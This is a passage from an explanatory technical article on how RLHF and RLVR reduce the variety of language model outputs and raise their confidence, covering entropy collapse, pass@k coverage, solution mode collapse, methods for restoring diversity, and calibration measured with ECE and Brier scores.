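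A close fit doesn't show that low entropy stopped the progress, because accuracy and entropy would also level off together if a model had learned all it could from its training problems. Cui and colleagues add that other researchers saw different patterns when they used other models or trained on answers from outside the model, so the curve may not hold for every model or training method.

Their explanation for the fall in entropy is more general. For a simplified model, they show that one training step changes entropy by about

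−η · Cov(log π(y | x), π(y | x) · A(y))

where η is the learning rate, A is the answer's advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. If A is correct, training might raise its share to 90%, and entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If B is correct, raising its share to 30% increases entropy to 0.61. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, which means that training mostly reinforced answers the model already favoured. It was highest on easy problems.

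Experiments that change the training give better evidence that low entropy does harm. Cui and colleagues applied a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance, which kept entropy higher. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the software they used, reports that this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8% to 52.2%. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the score rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only about two points on average.

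More randomness doesn't always help. Cui and colleagues found that simply rewarding entropy was ineffective. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus for answers that were unlikely under the base model. The bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle that often has many solutions, but worsened them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with fewer solutions. A penalty for unlikely answers had the opposite effect on both.

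Where the randomness occurs may also matter. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is higher at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks its own work. Extra randomness at these points could lead to a new method, but in the middle of a calculation it is more likely to cause a mistake.

### Can a bonus make RLHF explore?

RLHF has a similar problem, because raters can't choose an answer that the model never gives them. Some developers run RLHF in rounds and have people compare new answers from the latest model each time. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) calls the usual approach passive because it relies on the model's own randomness to produce new answers. The paper cites a theoretical result that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with 1/β. So the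 small values of β that concentrate a model on one answer can also make it very slow to find a better one.

An exploration bonus is meant to raise the reward model's scores for answers that raters have rarely seen. Earlier versions trained the reward model to fit the human comparisons and to maximize the highest attainable value of the RLHF objective. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of bonus has no effect on the language model under the usual KL penalty. The highest attainable value is β · log Z(x), and adding the same amount to every score increases it without changing any preference. Under a forward KL penalty, the bonus even favours answers that the reference model already gives often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that practical versions of these bonuses departed from the theory and often worked.

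The paper's own bonus lowers the probability of answers that the reference model tends to give, which leaves more probability for rarer ones. To avoid suppressing good answers, the bonus applies only to the answer that lost each comparison. The paper tests it over three rounds of DPO-style training, with a reward model instead of human raters. One Mistral model's answers beat the original model's 78.4% of the time without the bonus and 79.7–81.0% of the time with it. Answers from the models trained with the bonus were less probable under the reference model, but the share of distinct four-word sequences barely changed, from 84.2% to 84.2–84.5%.

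The bonus helped more when correct answers were rare. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that it couldn't solve within two attempts. They used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, checked by a program instead of a reward model. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, averaged over three tests, rose from 56.9% with ordinary DPO to about 62 or 63% with the bonus. Exploration bonuses may therefore matter more for tasks where the model seldom succeeds than for everyday chat, where it already produces acceptable answers.

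### Counting the problems a model can solve

The usual measure of what a trained model can still solve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, while a trained model always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. The trained model scores 70% however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 20% with one attempt, 67% with five, 74% with six and 97% with 16. The trained model is therefore better for someone who asks only once, but the base model is better for someone who can check 16 answers and keep a correct one.

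In practice, researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random set of k includes at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with more attempts, often tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in code and in problems with images, although most of those models had been instruction-tuned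 before RLVR.

They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The table gives its scores on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
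| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, while the score at 256 attempts hardly changed. Further training on Omni-MATH raised the score at one attempt by three points and lowered the score at 256 by more than four. Yue and colleagues' results are more mixed than their statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones as the number of attempts grows. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did on the Omni-MATH test.

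A model that scores lower at 256 attempts may still be able to solve the same problems. If its chance of solving a problem on each attempt falls from 2% to 0.1%, its pass@256 on that problem falls from 99% to 23%.

The trained models solved few problems that the base models could not. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had failed to solve only one of them. Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's lines of reasoning already existed in the base model, because the base model assigned them a fairly high probability, but they tested this on only two problems.

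Low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling more randomly can change a model's wording without restoring a solution method it has nearly stopped using.

Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) didn't help either. Accuracy at one attempt stayed about the same, but the score at 128 attempts (pass@128) was much lower than without the penalty. This conflicts with the theory, as does Kirk and colleagues' finding that raising β made summaries less varied. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@128, but those runs were also shorter, which could explain some of the gain.

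### Luck, longer training and outside help

Some of the base model's successes at large k could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A fairer comparison would count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct.

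They checked this by hand for a small set of problems. For the school mathematics problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, they read every solution that reached the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that seemed easy to guess, the figures were five of six and four of six. Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, which also appears in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests. But these samples are too small to show how much of the base model's lead would remain if every attempt were judged on its reasoning.

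Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that are "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". But length alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Qwen model in the table above solved fewer problems as its training went on, when given 256 attempts at each. The choice of problems and how developers keep training stable could matter more than the number of steps.

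Outside information can help a model solve more problems. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This kind of imitation can also make a model's answers more uniform, as it did in the Think line of Olmo 3, so a model can give less varied solutions to each problem and still solve more problems overall.

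*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This improved scores at both one and 256 attempts on base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The result shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but not that the model could have found the new methods without a teacher.

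### Counting the ways to solve one problem

Pass@k doesn't distinguish a model that can produce five solutions to a problem from one that always gives the same solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) therefore introduces ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions. The problems include colouring a graph, reaching a target number and choosing ingredients under a set of constraints. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it gives, so rewording doesn't count as variety.

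Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem give different solutions, which is 1 minus the collision probability of the correct answers. If a model splits its correct answers 50–50 between two solutions, the measure is 50%. If the split is 90–10, it is 18%, even if every answer is correct.

Researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of problem. Variety among correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. The original model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms, it did so for only 22, the lowest of the three results.

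Seven recent commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were also very repetitive. They answered 99.1% of the questions in the first three levels correctly, but two correct answers to the same question gave different solutions only 23% of the time. The Python problems had several hundred solutions on average, and 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol included between one and four of them. The researchers tested only the finished models, so these results don't show whether RLVR caused the repetition. The researchers also didn't ask the models to vary their answers, and users often need only one correct solution.

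D'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss of rare solutions to the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues described, in which common answers receive more updates. Gai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, based on which correct solutions happen to be sampled. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. In eight samples, the first has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, and the second only a 15% chance. If only the first appears, training gives it a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, as if the second were wrong. At β = 0.1, the optimum then multiplies the odds in favour of the first solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

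Gai and colleagues call this selection bias and add a second cause, reinforcement bias. Even if training finds every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it started with. The most common solution gains the most, but their relative probabilities stay the same, so this step doesn't make the correct answers less varied. In their account, the narrowing comes from the solutions the sample missed.

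A training method that stores rare successes gives some support to these explanations. D'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 90% compared with ordinary training, and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. When they instead repeated each solution in proportion to how often the model had found it, variety was lower but overall accuracy was about the same. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from storing successes, and some of the gain in variety from training on them equally.

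### What carries over to RLHF and larger models?

RLHF also learns from the model's own samples, so it can miss a good answer that the model seldom gives. But a reward model gives graded scores. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, a checker gives each one zero and GRPO learns nothing. A reward model can still score a mediocre joke above a bad one, which moves the model towards better jokes. RLHF also usually keeps a KL penalty, which many RLVR runs omit. We therefore can't use the RLVR numbers to estimate how much RLHF reduces exploration.

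Pass@k is also hard to apply to the tasks where people most want variety. A program can't check whether a story is good, and a person who reads 256 stories to find one worth keeping has done much of the selection themselves. The closest equivalent would be to ask people whether any of a few answers from one model is better than the best answer from another.

These experiments also don't show the limit of what frontier systems can do. The largest models Yue and colleagues compared had 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether a model given much more training could overtake its base model. They suggest that a model might find methods it would not find in a single attempt if it explored better or worked through many steps with feedback from an environment. A developer can also start from a stronger base model or add solutions from another model.

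Whether a method was "already in the base model" depends on how many attempts we allow. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so it would eventually write any proof by chance. If training reduced the number of attempts needed to find a particular proof from a billion to ten, the model would have gained an ability that matters in practice.

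## Is the lost variety still in the model, and can it be kept?

A model that tells one joke 97% of the time may still be able to tell others, or training may have removed that ability. A better prompt can bring out variety that is still in the model, but only more training can restore an ability it has lost. Much of the variety seems to still be there, but strongly one-sided training can also stop a model from giving a different answer when a user asks for one.

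### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the method that produced the jokes about a latte in therapy and a cold brew on a gap year, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues expect this to work because a narrowed model gives the most likely response to each request, and that response depends on the request. The most likely response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but the most likely response to a request for five is a list of different jokes, because a list that repeated one joke five times would be very unusual text. They also argue that asking for probabilities makes the model approximate the full range of jokes it learned from its original training text.

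In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking for one answer at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Scores from human evaluators rose by 25.7%, and more capable models tended to gain more. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones below a chosen probability.

These gains are relative to asking for a single answer, so they could come entirely from asking for a list, not from the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, directly compared lists with and without probabilities. They measured coverage by scoring each distinct answer from 1 to 10 for quality and dividing the total by the highest total possible. If 50 answers include 27 distinct ones with an average score of 4, the coverage is 108 out of 500, or about 22%.

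Two models gave up to 200 answers per question to 92 open-ended questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 26.1% coverage when the prompt asked it to list every answer it could think of, and 23.8% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For GPT-4o, the figures were 24.8% and 19.6%. Zhang and colleagues' original version puts the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In that version, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, but neither model did as well as with the plain list.

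Most of the added variety therefore probably comes from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. But Liu and colleagues tested only two fairly old models and asked for as many answers as possible, whereas Zhang and colleagues typically asked for about five at a time because longer lists lowered quality. Asking for probabilities may still help with short lists or stronger models.

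Asking for a list gives more varied answers but lowers their quality. When Liu and colleagues chose a model at random for each question, they got an average of 13.7 different answers from 50 separate requests and 27.8 from 50 listed answers, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers also got worse further down a list, and on another set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long as single answers. Lists therefore suit short answers, such as titles for a memoir, better than long ones, such as finished stories.

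Asking a different model can also help. Liu and colleagues calculated that picking the best of 18 models for each question would raise coverage from the best single model's 23.8% to 33.0%. A program they trained to predict the best model for each question reached 26.3%.

### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Raising the temperature to recover rare answers makes every unlikely token likelier, and most of those tokens are unlikely for good reason. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined next-token probabilities in 14 models and found that a few tokens typically have almost all the probability, followed by a long tail in which good and bad tokens are mixed.

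Suppose one suitable token has a probability of 90%, nine other suitable tokens have 1% each, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 1%. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other suitable tokens | 1,000 unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 63% |

Each unsuitable token remains rare, but there are so many that together they soon make up most of the probability. The risk also builds with each choice, so at a temperature of 1.5, an answer with ten such choices has only about a 5% chance of avoiding every unsuitable token.

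Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the problem would remain even if every suitable token ranked above every unsuitable one, assuming that probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If only the top two tokens are suitable, a temperature low enough to make the third negligible also makes the second rare. So if a model must almost never give an invalid answer, each point with a real choice cuts the share of valid answers it effectively uses by at least about half. After ten such points, it effectively uses at most about one valid answer in 1,000.

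Sampling methods such as top-k and nucleus sampling discard low-ranked tokens, which works only if the suitable tokens rank first. To check whether they do, the researchers took tokens from as far down as rank 80,000 at a point in a story, let the model finish the text from each one, and had a language model judge whether the result made sense. Many low-ranked tokens led to good text, but bad tokens were mixed in among them. A cutoff therefore removes good alternatives, lets in nonsense, or does both.

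In another test, the researchers drew the first two tokens only from those that had led to valid text, then sampled normally. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for no cutoff, although these figures all varied widely between cases. So a model can write something different and sensible if it starts differently. But finding the right starts requires finishing and judging a text for every candidate token, which is far too slow for everyday use.

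The evidence is clearer when there is a known list of valid answers. Asked to name a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above all others. A sampler given only the number of valid tokens at each step, and not which ones they were, could therefore use a cutoff to produce all the states equally often without errors. The valid answers were all still in the model, but their probabilities were very uneven. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much newer GPT-5.5, which repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They leave open which stage of training makes the probabilities so uneven.

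### When a model stops taking the other side

A prompt can help only if the model still responds to it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether post-training can remove this responsiveness. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. One is about how closely to plan a holiday, and the better answer depends on how much uncertainty the traveller is happy to live with.

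The questions cover six pairs of opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each pair, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one to favour each side. They then tested both copies on questions kept out of training, including every question about work or family.

A model can lose variety in two ways. In default collapse, it nearly always takes the side it was trained to favor when the prompt doesn't specify a view. In steerability loss, it also fails to take the other side when the prompt describes that side's values and tells the model to follow them. A multiple-choice question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instructions for both sides.

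The table shows results for Llama 3.1 after SFT on multiple-choice questions. A language model rated the written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully supports the side named in the row.

| Test | Before training | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Written answers, no instruction: support for the trained side | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
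| Written answers, told to take the other side: support for that side | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The model almost lost the ability to take the other side in multiple choice, even on topics it wasn't trained on. It lost much less of this ability in writing, where the final model still leaned towards the other side when told to. GPT-4.1 mini also kept most of this ability in writing until late in its training.

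Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the model was refusing the instruction or couldn't tell which answer matched it. They described one set of values to the model and asked which of the two answers expressed those values. The share of questions that Llama got right for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. On most questions where the model failed to follow instructions, it also failed to recognise the matching answer. The researchers conclude that refusal accounts for only a small part of the loss.

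But random guessing would get both sides right about 25% of the time, so 11% is too low to be explained by guessing. The model may instead have picked its trained answer whatever the question was, which would lower its score even if it still understood both sides. That would also explain why it could write arguments for a view that it almost never chose from a list.

To see whether they could reverse the loss, the researchers trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The quick recovery suggests that the ability was suppressed, not erased. It doesn't prove that better recognition made the models more steerable, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, and practice on one may have carried over to the other.

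RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini also produced default collapse and steerability loss, and steerability fell further at smaller β. The RLHF results are harder to interpret because in most settings the models came to put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters the test compared. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

Ordinary post-training has many aims, but most of these runs favoured the same side in every example. The 0.9% figure therefore indicates what extreme training can do and is not an estimate for commercial chatbots. It also means that a narrow default and an inability to change are separate faults, and that a developer can fix the inability to change while the default stays narrow.

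### Separating variety from closeness to the base model

Slocum and colleagues split the two jobs that β does in standard RLHF. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety and closeness to the reference model separate weights. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] + w · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over those answers, so it is higher when the reference model finds them unlikely. If w equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. The optimum is

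π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/w) · exp(r(x, y)/w)

In the earlier example, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 turned a 60–40 split among raters into 98–2. Raising w to 0.2 changes this to 88–12, and at w = 1 the model matches the raters' split.

A large w also weakens the reference model's influence. If a garbled text is a million times less likely than a good one under the reference model, then at β = 0.1 and w = 1 that factor shrinks to about four. Keeping garbled text out then depends much more on the reward model, whose scores also count for less.

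The method has the same effect on the optimum as applying a temperature of w/β to whole answers. This brings the answers' probabilities closer together without changing their order. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time and can reverse that order, making a bad answer more likely than a good one.

Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO version of their method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared it with ordinary DPO at higher temperatures, using three measures of variety and three of quality. Their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations, and in six it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. The quality of its text fell as w increased, but most of the text remained readable even at high settings.

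The method also helped on the hardest school mathematics problems, where it scored 10% higher than ordinary DPO when each model had 128 attempts. But ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, and raising w lowered accuracy at the first attempt. Someone who wants one answer to a routine question would do better with the narrower model.

### Changing what the reward counts

Another approach leaves the KL penalty alone and changes the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues use it to cancel out the reference model's odds between equally good answers, which ordinary training preserves. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a good answer that the reference model often gives, the anchor, and raises the rewards of rarer good answers just enough to make them equally likely at the optimum:

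new r(y) = r(anchor) + β · [log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(y)]

If a model initially gives three correct solutions 40, 30 and 20% of the time and each earns a reward of 1, the first can serve as the anchor. With β = 0.1, the rewards for the other two rise to about 1.03 and 1.07, and at the optimum the model gives each solution a third of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The developer still has to choose how good an answer must be, and differences in quality above that threshold no longer matter. MARA also counts each wording as a separate answer, so a joke with a thousand good wordings would get far more probability than a joke with ten.

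DARLING, the method in *Jointly reinforcing diversity and quality in language model generations* (2025), rewards variety and quality together. One simple way to do this is to multiply an answer's quality score by the share of the other samples that differ from it. If six of eight jokes are the same and all eight have a quality score of 0.8, each copy gets a reward of 0.23 and each of the two unique jokes gets 0.8. Gibberish with a quality score of zero gets no reward, even if it differs from every other sample.

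Sinha and colleagues' frequency-adjusted rewards work in a similar way, but their tasks had a finite list of valid answers. For stories or advice, the result depends on how the program determines whether two answers differ. If new wording is enough, the model can earn the reward by rephrasing the same idea.

### Choosing the mix of views

Beyond variety, a developer may want a model to give each view about as often as people hold it. Dierking and colleagues explain that group distributional preference optimization does this with annotated data. The model first draws a belief, in proportions set by the developer, and then writes an answer that fits it. Training uses a KL term to match the proportions and a form of DPO to improve the answers for each belief. On the question about income inequality, the model could favour a higher minimum wage 55% of the time and still learn to argue well for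 the other three policies. But the method needs preference data in which each answer is labelled with a belief, and its developers acknowledge that many real datasets lack these labels.

Dierking and colleagues' own proposal uses a language model to identify the views. The developer chooses a target mix, q, and training adds a penalty, weighted by λ, when the model's actual mix, p, moves away from it. At the optimum,

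p(view) ∝ p_RLHF(view)^(β/(β+λ)) · q(view)^(λ/(β+λ))

where p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose that mix is 98–2, the target is 60–40 and β is 0.1. At λ = 0.1 the result is about 90–10, and at λ = 0.9 it is 68–32.

The penalty changes how often each view appears, but it doesn't change the distribution of answers that RLHF produced within each view. A model could argue for a tax half the time and against it half the time, and still repeat the same argument whenever it takes a given side.

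In practice, the researchers match the target across many prompts together, which takes fewer samples than matching it for each prompt. A model could therefore meet the target and still give the same view every time someone repeats a question. In two preliminary tests, they rewarded one side of one pair of values and set a target mix of views for another pair. The models moved towards the rewarded side, and their views on the other pair moved closer to the target mix.

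### More names, same story

Higher scores for variety don't guarantee more varied ideas. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, and counted how often the doctor's name, the doctor's gender and the family relationship changed. Soft Preference Learning made these details more varied. In the printed examples, the doctor is named Amelia in both stories from ordinary DPO, but Alanna in one story and Emma in another from Soft Preference Learning.

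The plots hardly change. Both DPO stories are about a frail or ailing father, and the other two are about a mother with cancer and an unconscious sister. The examples from DPO at a higher temperature are also about seriously ill siblings. Six short stories are too few to be conclusive, and a prompt about a doctor and a relative makes this plot likely. But in the main experiment, the measure of variety in content also changed less than the other two measures, and it fell at the highest temperatures. Counting names would not detect this problem, so a better test would have judges compare the stories' narratives, as D K and Hatzel did, before and after a change in training.

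## Does narrowing make a model more accurate or only more confident?

When a question has one right answer, narrowing makes a model more accurate if it settles on that answer, which depends on which answer was most likely before RLHF. Either way, concentrating probability on one answer makes the model look more confident.

### Sharpening a right answer and a wrong one

Typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text, would sharpen a model's distribution over answers by raising each answer's probability to some power γ and rescaling. The table shows the effect on two questions when γ is 3.

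| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: the truth | 40% | 88% |
| Question 1: each of five errors | 12% | 2.4% |
| Question 2: a common misconception | 50% | 78% |
| Question 2: the truth | 30% | 17% |
| Question 2: another error | 20% | 5% |

Sharpening clears away the scattered errors on the first question, but on the second it entrenches the misconception and nearly halves the truth's share.

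Sampling one answer per question gives the right answer 35% of the time before sharpening and 52.5% after. The most likely answer to each question stays the same. It is right for the first question and wrong for the second, so always choosing it gives 50% accuracy both before and after. But the average probability of the most likely answer rises from 45% to 83%. Single samples become more accurate, but the model has learned nothing new, and its confidence now looks much too high.

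RLHF can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences, because rewards can change which answer is most likely. At β = 0.1, the true answer becomes as likely as the misconception if 51.3% of raters prefer it, and about 35 times as likely if 60% do. If most raters share the misconception, RLHF instead makes the true answer less likely relative to the misconception.

### How to measure calibration

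Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
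| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 10.5 points, which papers usually write as 0.105.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table gets 68% of its answers right, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer 68% confidence. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.216, and one that always gave 68% confidence would score 0.218, so they are about equally good by this measure.

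### Token probabilities before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. Yet the base and RLHF models did equally well on average in multiple-choice exams. Sharpening would produce this pattern, since it raises confidence without changing which option comes first. It can't explain why RLHF also brought a large improvement on TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions, but OpenAI hadn't checked whether its RLHF data included questions from that test.

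If training had raised every probability to the same power, a single temperature setting could undo it. For example, a temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses sharpening with γ = 2.5. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried adjusting the temperature of an RLHF model at Anthropic. The model's calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature can't fix.

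Later work suggests that a single temperature is often too crude. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they trained a small add-on that sets a temperature for each token. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO model had an ECE of 0.195. A single temperature cut this to 0.113, while further training for calibration cut it to 0.024. Training only for low ECE brought it almost to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, no better than random guessing.

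Base models tend to be well calibrated because the loss used in text prediction penalises poor calibration, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one answer, it could lower its loss by moving some of that probability to other answers. Training should find such a simple improvement, as long as the model can predict its own likely answer before it starts writing. Rewards for preferred or correct answers don't penalise poor calibration in this way.

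Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share, so narrowing raises confidence by definition. Across more than 650 tests, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. The theory predicts this because SFT uses the same kind of loss as text prediction.

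Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a modest share of the samples. Training that narrows such a model towards its most common answer could bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

Post-training also worsens calibration in more recent open models, while improving their accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters.

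| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, caused some of the increase in calibration error. Without it, the post-trained models' average ECE was 0.19 instead of 0.22, still about three times the base models' 0.06. The comparison covers everything each company did after pre-training, so the increase can't all be attributed to RLHF.

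### Do confident answers become less reliable?

Someone who accepts only answers above a certain confidence needs to know how often those answers are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B on 22,267 factual questions at different stages of its training. They called an answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

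| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. But confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions, a much larger increase in absolute terms. Users of the final model therefore get many more confident answers but can trust each one a little less. The base model's confident answers were right about 96% of the time, in line with their stated threshold, and the final model's were right about 87% of the time.

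These figures are more reliable for direction than for size. Two of the paper's tables conflict on whether post-trained models are more or less accurate than their base models on these questions.

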